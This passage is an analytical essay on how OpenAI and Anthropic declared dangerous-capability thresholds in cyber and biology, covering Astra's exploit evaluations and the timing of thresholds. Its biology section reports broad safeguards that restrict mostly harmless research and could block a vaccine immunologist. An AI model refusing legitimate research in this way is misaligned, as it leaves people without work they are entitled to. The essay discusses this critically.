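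OpenAI has published more evidence for its cyber decision. On 7 August, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out that its model Astra had reached the Critical level, and that it was pausing internal work on Astra that didn't meet stricter security requirements. By 1 September, OpenAI was confident that the model had reached that level. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that the model got a perfect score on a test of writing exploits for known flaws. In a second test, on 20 more recent flaws, it also found and used two other flaws that nobody had reported. In an expert-led assessment, it broke into a well-defended browser and took full control of a well-defended operating system by combining unknown flaws.

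OpenAI's definition refers to "many" such systems, but its detailed examples come from one browser and one operating system. In Irregular's tests, GPT-6 Astra had no success against fully hardened targets. Both findings could be right, because breaking into one program is a smaller task than attacking a whole organisation, and because OpenAI tested the model with abilities that it restricts in the public version. But another company with the same evidence might have waited longer before declaring the model Critical.

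The Critical rating for GPT-6 Cyber, a version for vetted security researchers, was less surprising. CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating* reports that the model's predecessor, GPT-5.6 Cyber, was rated only High.

The definitions may change again. Constantin (2026) reported in August that OpenAI was rewriting its safety framework after the Hugging Face breach. OpenAI seems not to have published a new version by early December, and Anthropic seems not to have revised its thresholds since July.

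### Order within a field

In both fields, the companies declared the lower level first. In cyber, the higher level followed about seven months later. In biology, neither company seems to have declared the higher level, so the gap is at least 16 months at both. Premise 3 predicts this pattern within a single field.

In cyber, though, models were almost certain to reach High before Critical, because a model that can break into many well-defended systems by itself can also do most of what High requires. The seven months show how quickly models moved from one level to the next, but they provide little evidence about whether known attacks come before new ones, especially as agents had already found some zero-days in 2024 and 2025, before OpenAI applied High.

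Biology is a better test because a model that worked like a biological design tool could reach the higher level first, though the companies judge that this hasn't happened. The Indian Express' *Anthropic blocks weapons work queries on Claude AI from China, Russia users* reports that, according to Anthropic, Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 were not capable enough to help a skilled user much with dangerous biological research, while its newer models can handle far more complex scientific work. Opus 4 was the first model Anthropic released with the CB-1 safeguards, so the company was worried about novices before it was worried about experts doing research.

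The gap in biology is probably shorter than the dates suggest. The dates for the lower threshold are early, because the companies acted before they knew that novices could benefit, and the Boston trial, which began soon afterwards, found no clear gain. The date for the higher threshold is late, because Anthropic made CB-2 harder to reach in May 2026. If novices first got substantial help in February 2026 and some model met the old wording of CB-2 by September, the gap would be seven months, the same as in cyber. Nobody knows whether either date is right, but the published record doesn't rule them out.

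Commercial incentives could widen the gap too. OpenAI has promised to halt development at Critical until it specifies adequate safeguards, so declaring that level early can interrupt its work. Its decision on Astra shows that it will sometimes accept that risk, though it released the model two days after declaring that it had reached Critical.

### Blocking a threat that nobody has described

Safeguards can be narrower for known threats than for novel ones. To stop novices from making known weapons, a developer can have specialists describe the dangerous methods and train a filter to recognise them. It can't do this for a weapon that nobody has invented, so it has to restrict whole areas of research, most of which is harmless.

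In May 2026 Anthropic blocked a scientist who was using Claude to prepare a grant application for research that could have made the chikungunya virus more dangerous. Such research can also help people develop vaccines. Anthropic grew more concerned when it found signs that the research was for a military body, but it said that it could not always tell weapons work from medicine in such cases and had chosen to be cautious.

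CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons* reports that Anthropic now applies tighter rules to a wider range of biology requests. This resembles what its policy promises for models that reach the CB-2 threshold, although the company doesn't think any of its models has. An immunologist working on a vaccine could well ask the questions that these rules restrict. To address this problem, OpenAI said in its 2025 post that it planned to give special access to institutions it has vetted, which would help the immunologist if her university is one of them.
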